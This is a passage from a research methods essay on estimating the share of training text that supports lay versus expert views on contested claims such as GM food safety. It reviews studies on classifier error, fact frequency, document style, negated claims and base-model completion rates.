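Classifying a much larger sample would take a lot of computing time. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) report in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that classifying 100,000 documents took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, the sample of 500,000 would take five days. Finding 400 relevant documents would mean classifying 40 million, which would take more than a year.

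False positives are another problem, especially for rare claims. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if this share is 0.1% and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of what it flags is harmless. If a claim appears in one document per 100,000, the same false-positive rate would produce about 100 false hits for every real one.

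The simplest solution is to retrieve relevant documents first and classify only those. Jia and colleagues did this for medical claims, and *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) did it for US Supreme Court cases. But the resulting t covers only documents that match the search. If campaigners write "frankenfood" and scientists write "genetically engineered crops", the choice of search terms could determine which side's view appears more common.

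Dobi and colleagues avoid this by giving every item some chance of selection. They use a model to score how likely each item is to break the rules, and sample high-scoring items more often. They then weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling.

Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, and 1,000 of them contain a keyword. If a researcher labels 500 of these, each one stands for two documents. If the researcher then labels 10,000 of the remaining 9,999,000, each one stands for about 1,000. This design is unbiased, but a single relevant document in the second sample would count as much as all the keyword documents together. The method therefore needs a scoring model that gives high scores to nearly all relevant documents, including those with unusual wording.

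The same weights can account for repetition. Pinterest's measure weights each item by its views. The equivalent for a training corpus is to count a passage once for each time the model trains on it, so a page that appears seven times in Olmo 3's final mix would count seven times.

### Political documents in open training data

Ceron and colleagues have come closest to measuring both t and m, although they studied political views instead of factual claims. They first published the study in September 2025 with data from OLMo 2, then expanded it to include Olmo 3, the Pile and RefinedWeb, another open web corpus.

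They first classified documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting non-political documents as neutral. For OLMo 2, they drew random samples from the first three training stages in the table below and used all the English documents from the last stage.

| OLMo 2 training data | Documents | Left | Right | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
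| Midtraining | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| Sample conversations | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Preference data | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

Uniform sampling worked here because the categories are so broad. Even so, only 5.8% of the pretraining documents received a political label.

The classifier for these counts was Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. On hand-labelled news articles it had a macro-F1 score of 71%, a measure that combines missed and false labels and averages the result across categories. The revised version of the study uses two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, with similar overall scores, and describes their mistakes in more detail. Qwen3.5 found 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones. Its labels imply a left-to-right ratio of about 1.2, while the true ratio in this test set was 1.8. If the classifiers make similar mistakes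 on web pages, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by more than the counts suggest.

However, error rates from news articles probably don't apply to the whole corpus. Qwen3.5 labelled about 10% of neutral news articles as political. At that error rate, more web pages would be wrongly labelled political than the 5.8% that Llama 3.3 labelled political in total, and the correction formula would give a negative share. Recipes and product pages are presumably much easier to recognise as neutral than balanced news reports.

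Ceron and colleagues also checked the direction of the imbalance without a classifier, by counting documents from news outlets with a known leaning. In RefinedWeb, 85.9% of the documents from these outlets came from left-leaning ones. But their list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so 79% of the listed outlets lean left. This check adds little unless the list reflects the actual mix of outlets.

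For the comparison with models, the researchers measured each document's stance on eight policy issues. Two annotators labelled 200 documents to test the classifiers. The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.655, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the issues, Qwen3.6 averaged 0.77 for precision (the fraction of its labels that were correct) and 0.88 for recall (the fraction of documents in each category that it found). It was least precise on law and order, at 0.69. These estimates are rough because some categories were very small. On one issue, only eight of the 200 documents opposed the policy.

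They then combined the labels for each issue into a score:

score = (support − oppose) ÷ (support + oppose)

The score is 2t − 1, where t is the share of documents supporting the policy among those that take a side. It ranges from −1, when all of these documents oppose the policy, to +1, when all support it. The next table gives the counts and scores for the Pile. Its second column shows which political side Ceron and colleagues associate with supporting each policy.

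| Policy | Supported by | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | left | 1,061 | 313 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society | left | 2,697 | 887 | +0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare state | left | 971 | 447 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | left | 792 | 559 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | right | 459 | 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | right | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 |
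| Liberal economic policy | right | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy | right | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 |

The study measured the models' stances using statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) in seven EU countries. The revised study sampled 2,160 answers to each statement, grouped the results into eight policy issues, and calculated the correlation between the model's stance and the documents' stance across those issues.

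For OLMo 2, the first version of the study reports an average correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.88 between the pretraining data and the base model, and 0.93 between the preference data and the model trained on it. The revised version also covers Pythia, an older family of models trained on the Pile. The correlation for Pythia was 0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93), which is not statistically significant.

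### How much eight policy issues can show

Sampling 2,160 answers gives a precise estimate of how a model responds to each statement, but the correlation is still based on only eight data points. By a standard calculation for eight independent points, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.98. With so few points, the Pythia result is compatible with no relationship and also with one as strong as OLMo 2's. Ceron and colleagues also suggest that political leanings already form in pretraining, partly because the correlations hardly rise in later stages. But with eight issues, the difference between 0.88 and 0.93 is almost no evidence for or against this.

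A high correlation between a model's stances and the Pile's scores could also reflect a general political leaning that the model and the text share, even if the model's stance on each issue had nothing to do with how many documents supported it. In the Pile, every policy associated with the left has a positive score and every policy associated with the right has a negative one. A model that supported all four left-wing policies and opposed all four right-wing ones, all with equal strength, would have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile's scores.

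The results also can't show that a model follows its own corpus in particular, because the stances in different pretraining corpora are so similar. In the revised study, their correlations range from 0.93 to 0.997, so a model that matches one corpus will nearly always match the others, including those it never trained on.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. To test for a causal effect, researchers would need to change the text and see whether the model changes. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) did this by further training existing models on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) applied the same approach to factual claims by varying the share of false statements in the added text. The OLMo 2 results make it plausible that a strong overall lean in the documents goes with a similar lean in the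 model, but they are not enough to predict a model's answer to a single question from t.

### Labelling lay and expert views

A study of lay and expert views could use the same procedure, but the labels would be harder to assign. An opinion piece about migration usually makes its position clear, but a news report about GM food may say that many shoppers distrust it, that scientists have found no evidence of harm and that research continues. Ceron and colleagues told their classifier to label a document neutral if its conflicting positions were truly balanced. Under that rule, an article that gave equal space to the two views of GM food would be left out of t, even though it presents the lay view as a serious possibility. It would be better to give documents that report both views their own label and publish their number alongside t.

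Attribution probably matters more here than it does for political opinion. Journalists often present the expert view as something scientists say, whereas a campaign leaflet can state the lay view as plain fact. Suppose that of 100 documents, 30 assert the lay view directly and 20 assert the expert view directly, while 5 attribute the lay view to someone and 45 attribute the expert view. Counting only direct assertions gives a t of 0.60, but counting attributed claims as well gives 0.35, which puts the expert view ahead. Which value is more useful depends on how much a model learns from attributed claims.

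*FACTWASH* (2026) has a labelling scheme that would allow both options. The labeller records separately whether each sentence marks the claim as uncertain and whether it attributes the claim to a source. A researcher could also label which side each sentence favours, then calculate t under each rule. Annotators should check the attribution labels especially carefully, because *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that language models answering questions about documents sometimes turned tentative or attributed statements into definite ones. If a model did the same when labelling, it would count "campaigners say GM food is unsafe" as a direct assertion of the lay view.

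A lay–expert study could at least include more than eight questions. With 50 independent questions, a correlation of 0.66 would have a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.79, which excludes zero. The main extra work would be labelling documents by hand. A classifier that recognises rebuttals of vaccine myths may miss rebuttals of myths about GM food, so each question would need its own labelled sample to estimate the classifier's error rates.

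## How training turns conflicting text into a preferred answer

Classifying every document on a question would give a researcher the exact value of t, but the model's answer also depends on how training combines documents that contradict each other.

The simplest possibility is that the model reproduces the frequencies in the text. Take one fixed opening, which the corpus continues with the lay answer a fraction t of the time and with the expert answer otherwise. If the model gives the lay answer a probability of q, its average training penalty is

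−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q = t. With t at 0.30 and logarithms to base 2, it is 0.88 at q = 0.30, 1.00 at q = 0.50 and 1.10 at q = 0.10. The formula includes no bonus for true answers or majority answers, so the model does best by matching the frequencies.

Real models depart from this. They may see a claim too rarely to learn it, and some documents may influence them more than others.

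### How often a fact has to appear

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the first problem in OLMo-7B, an earlier Allen Institute model with public training text. They took 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents that contained both names ("France" and "Paris") and checked whether the model could supply the second. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of a fact's document count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of recall.

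These probabilities presumably come from groups of facts, since the model either recalls a single fact or doesn't, and averaging over groups hides a lot of variation. Frequency predicts recall of individual facts less well. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. Using that count to predict recall gave the right answer for between 60% of facts in Spanish and 84% in Greek. The English figure was 82%, but the model recalls about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would be almost as accurate.

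Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models from scratch on English Wikipedia, so they could count everything the models had seen. They counted a sentence as stating a fact if it contained both names in the fact. The models chose the right answer 26% to 33% of the time on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79% to 89% of the time on more frequent facts. Judging by the overall scores, only about 3% of the test facts were in the more frequent group. In the researchers' fitted curve, a tenfold increase in frequency removes about a quarter of the best model's remaining errors and a smaller share of the others'.

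Neither study shows what happens when documents disagree. Both count any text in which the two names occur together, whatever it says about them, and neither counts text that gives a wrong answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses invented facts because it is hard to estimate how often a real fact appears in training data, even with full access to that data.

Recall also depends on how many documents state a claim, which t doesn't capture because it is a proportion. Nine documents against one gives a t of 0.90, as does 9,000 against 1,000, but a model may not have learned either claim from only ten documents.

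No fixed number of exposures guarantees that a model will learn a fact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a mixture of 320,000 invented biographies and ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters could complete almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. It began to improve steadily only when their share passed 30%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its average penalty more by learning general patterns in web text, until the biographies are common enough that storing them reduces the penalty more.

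Both sides of the GM food debate are probably common enough for a large model to learn, but a testbed may also include much more obscure questions, for which t could predict very little. The direction of a question can also matter. According to *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), OLMo models recognise a fact more readily when it runs from a frequent name to a rare one than when it runs the other way. Two logically equivalent questions could therefore give different values of m with the same corpus.

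These results mostly come from comparing facts that already differed in frequency. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed the frequency themselves. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, then trained three existing models a little further on text about them, varying how much more often a shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. The larger the imbalance, the more strongly all three models favoured the person who appeared with the fact more often, but the effect was almost ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2 (slopes of 0.531 and 0.054).

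### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested directly whether training favours correct answers. He generated 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one version of the training corpus, the errors were random. In another, they were coherent, meaning that the same false rule applied to every problem of a given type. He then trained models from scratch on each version.

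The usual way to score such a model is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This can make a model look as if it favours the truth when it only matches frequencies. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common in the text, and the model cannot predict which of ten possible wrong answers will appear. A model that matches frequencies gives 0.50 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each wrong one. The correct answer then beats any single wrong answer by ten to one because of mass splitting, the division of the probability of being wrong among many strings.

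Krestnikov avoids it by adding up every error that his generator could have produced:

aggregate share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take. The table shows the results for random errors in a model with 86 million parameters.

| Measure | Score | Points above 50 |
|---|---|---|
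| Aggregate share | 59.0% | 9.0 |
| Share against the one error in the text | 77.6% | 27.6 |
| Pair accuracy | 87.4% | 37.4 |

Pair accuracy is the fraction of problems on which the correct solution gets a higher average probability per token than the error in the text. It overstates the advantage of the correct answer about fourfold. In the most striking example, an experiment with a smaller model, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when the corpus used two false rules instead of one, while the aggregate share stayed at about 48%.

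Training modestly favors the correct answer over random errors. The preference is easier to see when errors outnumber correct answers. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one made up 20% of the solutions in the text, but the model assigned it 36% of the probability.

The models in the main experiments showed no preference for the correct answer over coherent errors. The correct answer's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across model sizes. Shorter strings tend to get more probability, and most of the shortfall below 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The pattern held in larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct answer's share was 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against coherent ones.

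In the one exception, a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct, and the correct answer got 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He also acknowledges that the word "compression" in his title is stronger than his results justify. He had expected false rules that take longer to describe to lose more probability, but two experiments that seemed to show this were measuring mass splitting instead.

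The small models' results also need caution. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters put less than half of the probability on the correct answer even when the errors were random, partly because they spread probability over strings that never occurred in the text. The smallest model did this even after training on a corpus with no errors, and put only 64% of the probability on the correct answer in a related test.

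Popular misconceptions seem closer to the coherent errors than to the random ones, because most people who hold the lay view give the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no question, such as whether GM food is safe, has only one wrong answer. Training therefore may not filter such errors out. The comparison is loose, though, because a false rule in arithmetic applies to thousands of problems, while a belief about GM food is a single claim with some connections to others, such as the idea that natural food is healthier.

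When a coherent error is more common than the truth in the training text, the model usually favours the error. When 60% of the text followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. These percentages count how often the false solution was more probable, not how probable it was, so they don't show that training amplifies the majority. A model that matched the text's frequencies perfectly on every problem would favour the false solution in all pairs as soon as its share passed 50%.

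### The style of a document

Krestnikov used the same style for both sides. In ordinary text, the expert view probably appears more often in formal writing, which would matter if models learned more from formal writing. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by fine-tuning models (training finished models further on a smaller set of texts). They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of personal details. One set appeared in five texts in one style and the other in five texts in a different style, so each set had a text share of 50%.

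Researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these texts, then measured how often it assigned higher probability to the details from the first style. A score of 50 means no preference.

| First style | Second style | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9 |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7 |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8 |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1 |
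| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3 |
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5 |

The strength of the preference varied considerably by type of fact. Newspaper style beat novel style on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. The newspaper version won about as often when the researchers wrote the test sentences like a novel, so the preference did not come from the style of those sentences.

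Other models showed the same tendency to different degrees. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 77.3 for newspapers against social media, well above Llama 2's 60.7. Within the Pythia family, larger models showed a stronger preference.

Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features of a text predict whether other texts will agree with it. If details in newspapers usually match those in other documents, and details in novels don't, a model can predict text better by giving newspapers more influence. To test this, they created two groups of fictional newspapers and added neutral texts that mostly agreed with one group. After fine-tuning, the model also favoured that group's claims about other people, for whom the added texts supported neither group. It could even learn to favour newspaper issues with volume numbers below 1,000 over those with higher numbers.

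The researchers then applied the method to newspaper and novel style. The preference for newspapers disappeared when supporting texts agreed equally often with each style, and reversed when nine out of ten agreed with the novels. This is good evidence that consistency can create or remove such a preference, but weaker evidence that consistency caused the original one because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not repeat the experiment in pretraining.

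If the hypothesis is right, formal style helps the expert view only because formal text tends to agree with the rest of the corpus. Consistency could favour the lay view on a subject where newspapers and websites repeat the same misconception.

No direct replication seems to have appeared. In the nearest later work, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) put conflicting information about invented people and things in the prompt and attributed each version to a different kind of source. Of the 13 models tested, 11 favoured information from either government agencies or newspapers over information from either named individuals or social media users. Repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse the preference. It is therefore plausible that source and repetition also compete during training, but text in a prompt can have a very different effect from the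 same text in a training set.

### Documents that deny a claim

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example of this difference in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated documents that reported it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document to warn that the claim was false. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5, a large open model, on the documents for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions to test whether it treated the claim as true.

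Before training, the average belief rate was 2.5%. Training on the documents without warnings raised it to 92.4%, and training on the documents with warnings raised it to 88.6%. The results were similar when a warning came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. But when the original model had the documents with warnings in its prompt, it accepted the claims only 15.3% of the time. The model could therefore understand the warnings, but including them in the training documents barely lowered the belief rate.

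The wording of the denial made a large difference. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, reduced the belief rate to 39.9%. Putting the negation inside the claim ("Ed Sheeran did not win") reduced it to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. In a smaller model, labelling the claims as fiction or saying they had a 3% chance of being true worked no better than the separate warnings, with belief rates above 97%.

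Part of the explanation seems to be that training can reach a solution in which the model rejects the claim, but does not remain at that solution. Mayne and colleagues trained a model on flagged documents alongside ordinary questions, with answers that either denied the claim or left it out. The model continued to reject the claim while predicting the flagged documents as accurately as a model that believed it. But when they continued training on the documents alone, the model's belief in the claim quickly rose.

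This creates a problem for the classification methods described earlier. In the invented example of a myth and its correction, t was 0.32, but 7,200 of the 10,200 passages that rejected the myth were debunkings that repeated it. If all the debunkings worked like the flagged documents and strengthened the myth, the model would in effect learn from 12,000 passages in favour and 3,000 against, a share of 0.80, which is the same as the naive search result. If half of them did, the share would be 0.56.

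Debunkings on real web pages are probably more effective than this, because many of them explain what is true or deny the claim in the same sentence that states it. Recording the form of each denial when labelling documents would still be useful. The sentence "GM food does not cause cancer" and a page headed "FALSE" that then describes the cancer scare both reject the claim, but they may have opposite effects on a model.

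### An effective text share

These results suggest replacing the plain count with a weighted one:

effective t = sum of (wᵢ × aᵢ) ÷ sum of wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the influence of document i on the model, and aᵢ is 1 if the document moves the model towards the lay view and 0 if it moves the model towards the expert view. The ordinary t weights all documents equally and counts each one as moving the model towards whatever the document asserts.

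The table applies this to the first section's invented corpus, in which 90 documents call a food unsafe and 210 call it safe.

| Assumption | Lay total | Expert total | Effective t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every document counts once | 90 | 210 | 0.30 |
| Expert documents count 1.5 times because of their formal style | 90 | 315 | 0.22 |
| 60 of the expert documents only flag the lay view as false, and strengthen it | 150 | 150 | 0.50 |
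| The 60 strengthen the lay view, and the other 150 count 1.5 times | 150 | 225 | 0.40 |

A researcher could use the same reasoning to see how easily unequal weights might overturn a result. If the lay view has a share of t, each expert document needs t ÷ (1 − t) times the influence of a lay document for the two views to have equal total influence. This ratio is 1.3 when t is 0.57 and 9 when t is 0.90.

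In Krestnikov's experiments, correct answers had about 1.4 times the influence of random errors when the two were equally common, and 2.3 times when errors were four times as common. Correct answers had about the same influence as most coherent errors. If differences on real questions are similar in size, they could easily reverse the result when t is 0.57, but probably not when it is 0.90. Denials can distort the estimate more, because a document that has the opposite of its intended effect takes support from the side it was meant to help and adds support to the other.

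Weights measured once can't be assumed to suit every count, because the preference for newspapers differed between models of similar size, grew with scale in one family and reversed when the surrounding text changed. Scores like Li and colleagues' 63.9 also can't serve as weights, because they measure how often one version wins, not by how much. It is better to calculate t under several plausible sets of weights and report the range. If the lay view leads under all of them, the corpus probably favors the lay view in its effect on the model too.

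### From small experiments to large-scale pretraining

It is unclear how far this applies to pretraining. Mayne and colleagues trained each model intensively on documents about one claim, most of which described it in detail as if it were true. In pretraining, text about a claim is scattered among documents on every other subject, usually along with text that disputes it. Learning what a label such as "fiction" or "false" implies is then more useful, because it helps the model predict other documents.

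Models generally identify Harry Potter as fictional. This may be because pretraining handles such labels better than fine-tuning does, or because the corpus contains many pages that plainly call him a character in a novel. Retracted scientific papers might be a better test, since the retraction notice usually appears above text that still states the paper's conclusions. However, copies from before the retraction and news reports about it would complicate the result.

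Experiments that train models from scratch avoid the problems of fine-tuning but use small models and artificial text. Krestnikov's largest model had about 3 billion parameters, and his cleanest results concern mathematics. He also found that models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs showed no preference for the true version when a consistent substitution, such as "Japan" for every "France", had altered half the text. He could not calculate a useful aggregate share for random substitutions because there were too many possible errors. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small part of the data may be a poor guide to a larger model's performance, because the larger model may have passed the point where it starts to store those facts.

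Invented conflicts may also differ from real ones inside the model. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models on contradictory biographies and tracked their predictions across layers. A model that had seen only one version of a person's life became steadily more certain of its answer, while a model that had seen two became less certain again in the last few layers, where the competing answer gained probability. Training had therefore kept both answers, which would be missed by looking only at the more likely one.

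Pham and colleagues could often switch the answer by replacing the output of one attention layer with that of a model trained on only one version. In Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters, this worked for 62% of the invented biographies but only 43% of a set of real-world facts. Models may resolve conflicts between two new biographies differently from conflicts between beliefs that appear in thousands of training documents.

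A better experiment would add invented claims to a full pretraining corpus. Some would appear mostly in formal text and others mostly in forum posts, and they would vary in their share of the text and in how they are denied. Because the claims would be unrelated, a single training run could include hundreds of them. Repeating the run with models of several sizes would show whether how much each factor matters changes with scale.

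## Base-model completion rates

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model, but many can download a base model, give it the openings of documents and record how often it continues with the lay view. This completion rate is most useful when a developer has published a model but not its training text, because researchers can't search the text directly.

### From next-token training to completion rates

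Next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, and an ideal model would match them at every token. It would therefore also match the frequencies of whole continuations, because the probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If 30% of the training documents with a certain opening go on to assert the lay view, 30% of the ideal model's completions of that opening would too.

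Real models make small errors on every token, and these could add up to a large error on the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why they often don't. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the training penalty. If this change is easy for a model to learn, training should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it is easy when the model can predict its answer before producing the first word. That is likely for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem that takes several steps of working.

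They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 responses and grouped those with the same meaning. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, the share of samples that gave the most common answer was usually close to the fraction of questions on which that answer was correct. The match was about as close for small models as for large ones. It was often poor when models wrote out their reasoning on mathematical problems, and also in instruction-trained models, which were typically overconfident. These results are a reason to use a base model and keep its answers direct.

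These calibration results are only indirect evidence of how the text is split between answers. A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on every question passes the test if it is right on 70% of them, even if the text is split 90 to 10 on some questions and 50 to 50 on others. The test questions also came from trivia and mathematics, where each question has one agreed answer and the text probably conflicts much less than it does over GM food.

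### Sampling completions or adding up probabilities

Researchers can measure a completion rate by having the model continue the same opening many times and classifying the results. They have to leave out completions that take no side to match the definition of t. If 60 of the 200 remaining completions give the lay view, the rate is 30%. The standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200), or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either way. If only one completion in five takes a side, researchers will need about 1,000 samples to get 200 usable ones.

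*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used sampling to simulate an opinion survey. Base models wrote a participant's replies to an interviewer without seeing the survey's answer options, and a second model assigned each reply to an option. The second model's agreement with an expert annotator had a kappa of 0.66, so it may have misclassified a fair number of replies. Researchers can correct for these errors as they would for a document classifier's, by labelling a random subset of the completions by hand.

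The other procedure skips sampling and adds the model's probabilities for every wording in an answer family:

P(lay view | opening) = sum of P(wording | opening) over all lay wordings

Computing the probability of a given continuation directly has no sampling error and can measure probabilities too small to show up in 200 samples. However, the researcher has to know in advance which wordings to test. The table gives invented probabilities for continuations of "Genetically modified food is".

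| Continuation | Side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | lay | 0.06 |
| dangerous | lay | 0.04 |
| bad for you | lay | 0.02 |
| safe | expert | 0.14 |
| harmless | expert | 0.04 |

The lay total is 0.12 and the expert total is 0.18, so the lay view has 40% of the listed probability. The other 0.70 belongs to continuations not on the list. Most of these may be neutral, such as "grown in many countries". But if lay wordings missing from the list account for 0.10, the lay share rises to 0.22 ÷ 0.40, or 55%.

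Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) give a simple test for this problem in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. Missing wordings can't change which answer leads if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. If those answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 gap, so the leading answer can't change. In the GM food example, the remaining 0.70 is larger than the 0.06 gap, so the test can't rule out a change.

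It therefore makes sense to sample some completions first and add any new wordings to the list. As with phrase counts, the list should not include both "safe" and "safe to eat", because the probability of "safe" already includes the longer phrase. It also includes "safe only in small amounts", which is another reason to read some samples. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the answer options in the prompt, along with a worked example, moved probability onto those options. But this makes the opening resemble an exam paper, and it reduced the accuracy of some base models.

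### Weighting the contexts

Both procedures measure the rate after one opening, whereas t covers every kind of document. The two are related by a weighted sum:

t = sum over contexts of (weight of the context × lay share within it)

Each context's weight is its share of all the text that takes a side. Suppose a model gives the lay view in 70% of completions after forum openings and 10% after encyclopedia openings, and both rates match the text. If forums and encyclopedias supply equal amounts of the text that takes a side, t is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.40. If forums supply 20% and encyclopedias 80%, t is 0.22. Without the weights, t could be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.70, and more samples would not narrow that range.

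In practice, the weight given to each kind of document has to come from the corpus. A researcher could in principle have a base model generate whole documents from an empty prompt and see what kinds appear, but so few documents discuss any narrow claim that the model would have to generate millions to produce enough relevant ones. If the corpus is secret, the best substitute is a range of weights based on open corpora. The weights matter less if the lay view leads in every context, because it then leads overall under any weights.

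An interview is one of many possible contexts, and results from Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that it brings completions closer to opinion polls. They compared the answers of three base models and their instruction-trained versions with people's answers to 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. They measured the difference as the fraction of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. This averaged 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the instruction-trained versions. The base models were at most slightly better than giving every option an equal share, which scores 0.27.

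Describing the respondent also changed the base models' answers. The differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans were about 70% as large as in the survey. An interview opening is therefore a poor choice for estimating t, because it leads the model to imitate people answering a poll, so the completion rates come closer to measuring s.

### Questions and flat assertions

Even without a forum or encyclopedia heading, a sentence's wording suggests what kind of document it comes from. "Is GM food safe?" could be the headline of a fact-checking page that rejects the lay view. "GM food is poisoning our children" is more likely to come from a campaign page that supports it. If so, a good base model will give the expert view more often after the question than after the assertion.

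The clearest evidence that the form of a prompt matters comes from a study of a different subject, what models write about their own inner lives. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tested ten questions in five forms, with 25 continuations of each question in each form, or 250 per form. For the 1-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2, 41.2% of continuations denied having an inner life when the prompt was a plain question. The rate was 53.6% when the prompt first stated that the system had no inner life, and 10.4% when it quoted a claim to have one and asked what had produced the sentence.

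The 43-point spread is far more than sampling error, but it exaggerates the effect of wording because the prompt about what produced a sentence asks a different question, one that leaves little to deny. It is fairer to compare the plain question with the one that includes the added statement, and these differ by about 12 points.

Šekrst also found that the opening affects who seems to be writing. Across the base model's training, 74% of the continuations in which the model described itself as an AI came after the opening of a story about a chatbot. After plain questions, it described itself as an AI less than 1% of the time.

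*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that even changing only the syntax of a statement moved models' stances by about half a point to more than one point on an agree–disagree scale. This was more than sampling noise, but the topic made a larger difference than the wording.

No published study seems to have compared questions with assertions on topics where the public and experts disagree, so the effect of debunking pages is still a plausible guess. To test it, a researcher could write several questions and several assertions as openings for each claim, then report the rates for the two kinds separately. An opening such as "GM food is dangerous because" would be a poor choice, since it leaves almost no room for the expert view.

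A trailing space can also spoil a prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give an example in which a model completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but gave a distance from Spain when there was a space after "is". Llama models usually treat a space and the word after it as a single token, so a space as its own token is rare in their training data except before numbers.

### Length, rival wordings and temperature

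Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe in *Surface Form Competition* how different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, because few people write the longer form. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings removes this problem if the list of wordings is nearly complete.

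Holtzman and colleagues instead divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This improved accuracy on most of their multiple-choice tests, but it is the wrong correction for estimating a view's share of the text, because it can rank a minority answer first. In an invented example, "dangerous", the lay view, has a probability of 0.02 after an opening about GM food and 0.001 after the neutral phrase, while "safe" has 0.06 and 0.006. "Dangerous" has only 25% of the two answers' combined probability after the opening, but its corrected score is 20, compared with 10 for "safe".

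Long answers tend to score lower than short ones because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. A common remedy is to average the log probability over the tokens. This can help in choosing between answers, but the averages are no longer probabilities and can't be added to give a view's share of completions.

Sampling avoids both problems because a classifier counts long and short completions equally. The completions need to be long enough to show whether the text supports or rejects the claim. A debunking page may describe a myth for several sentences before rejecting it, so a completion cut off after 20 tokens could be mistaken for support.

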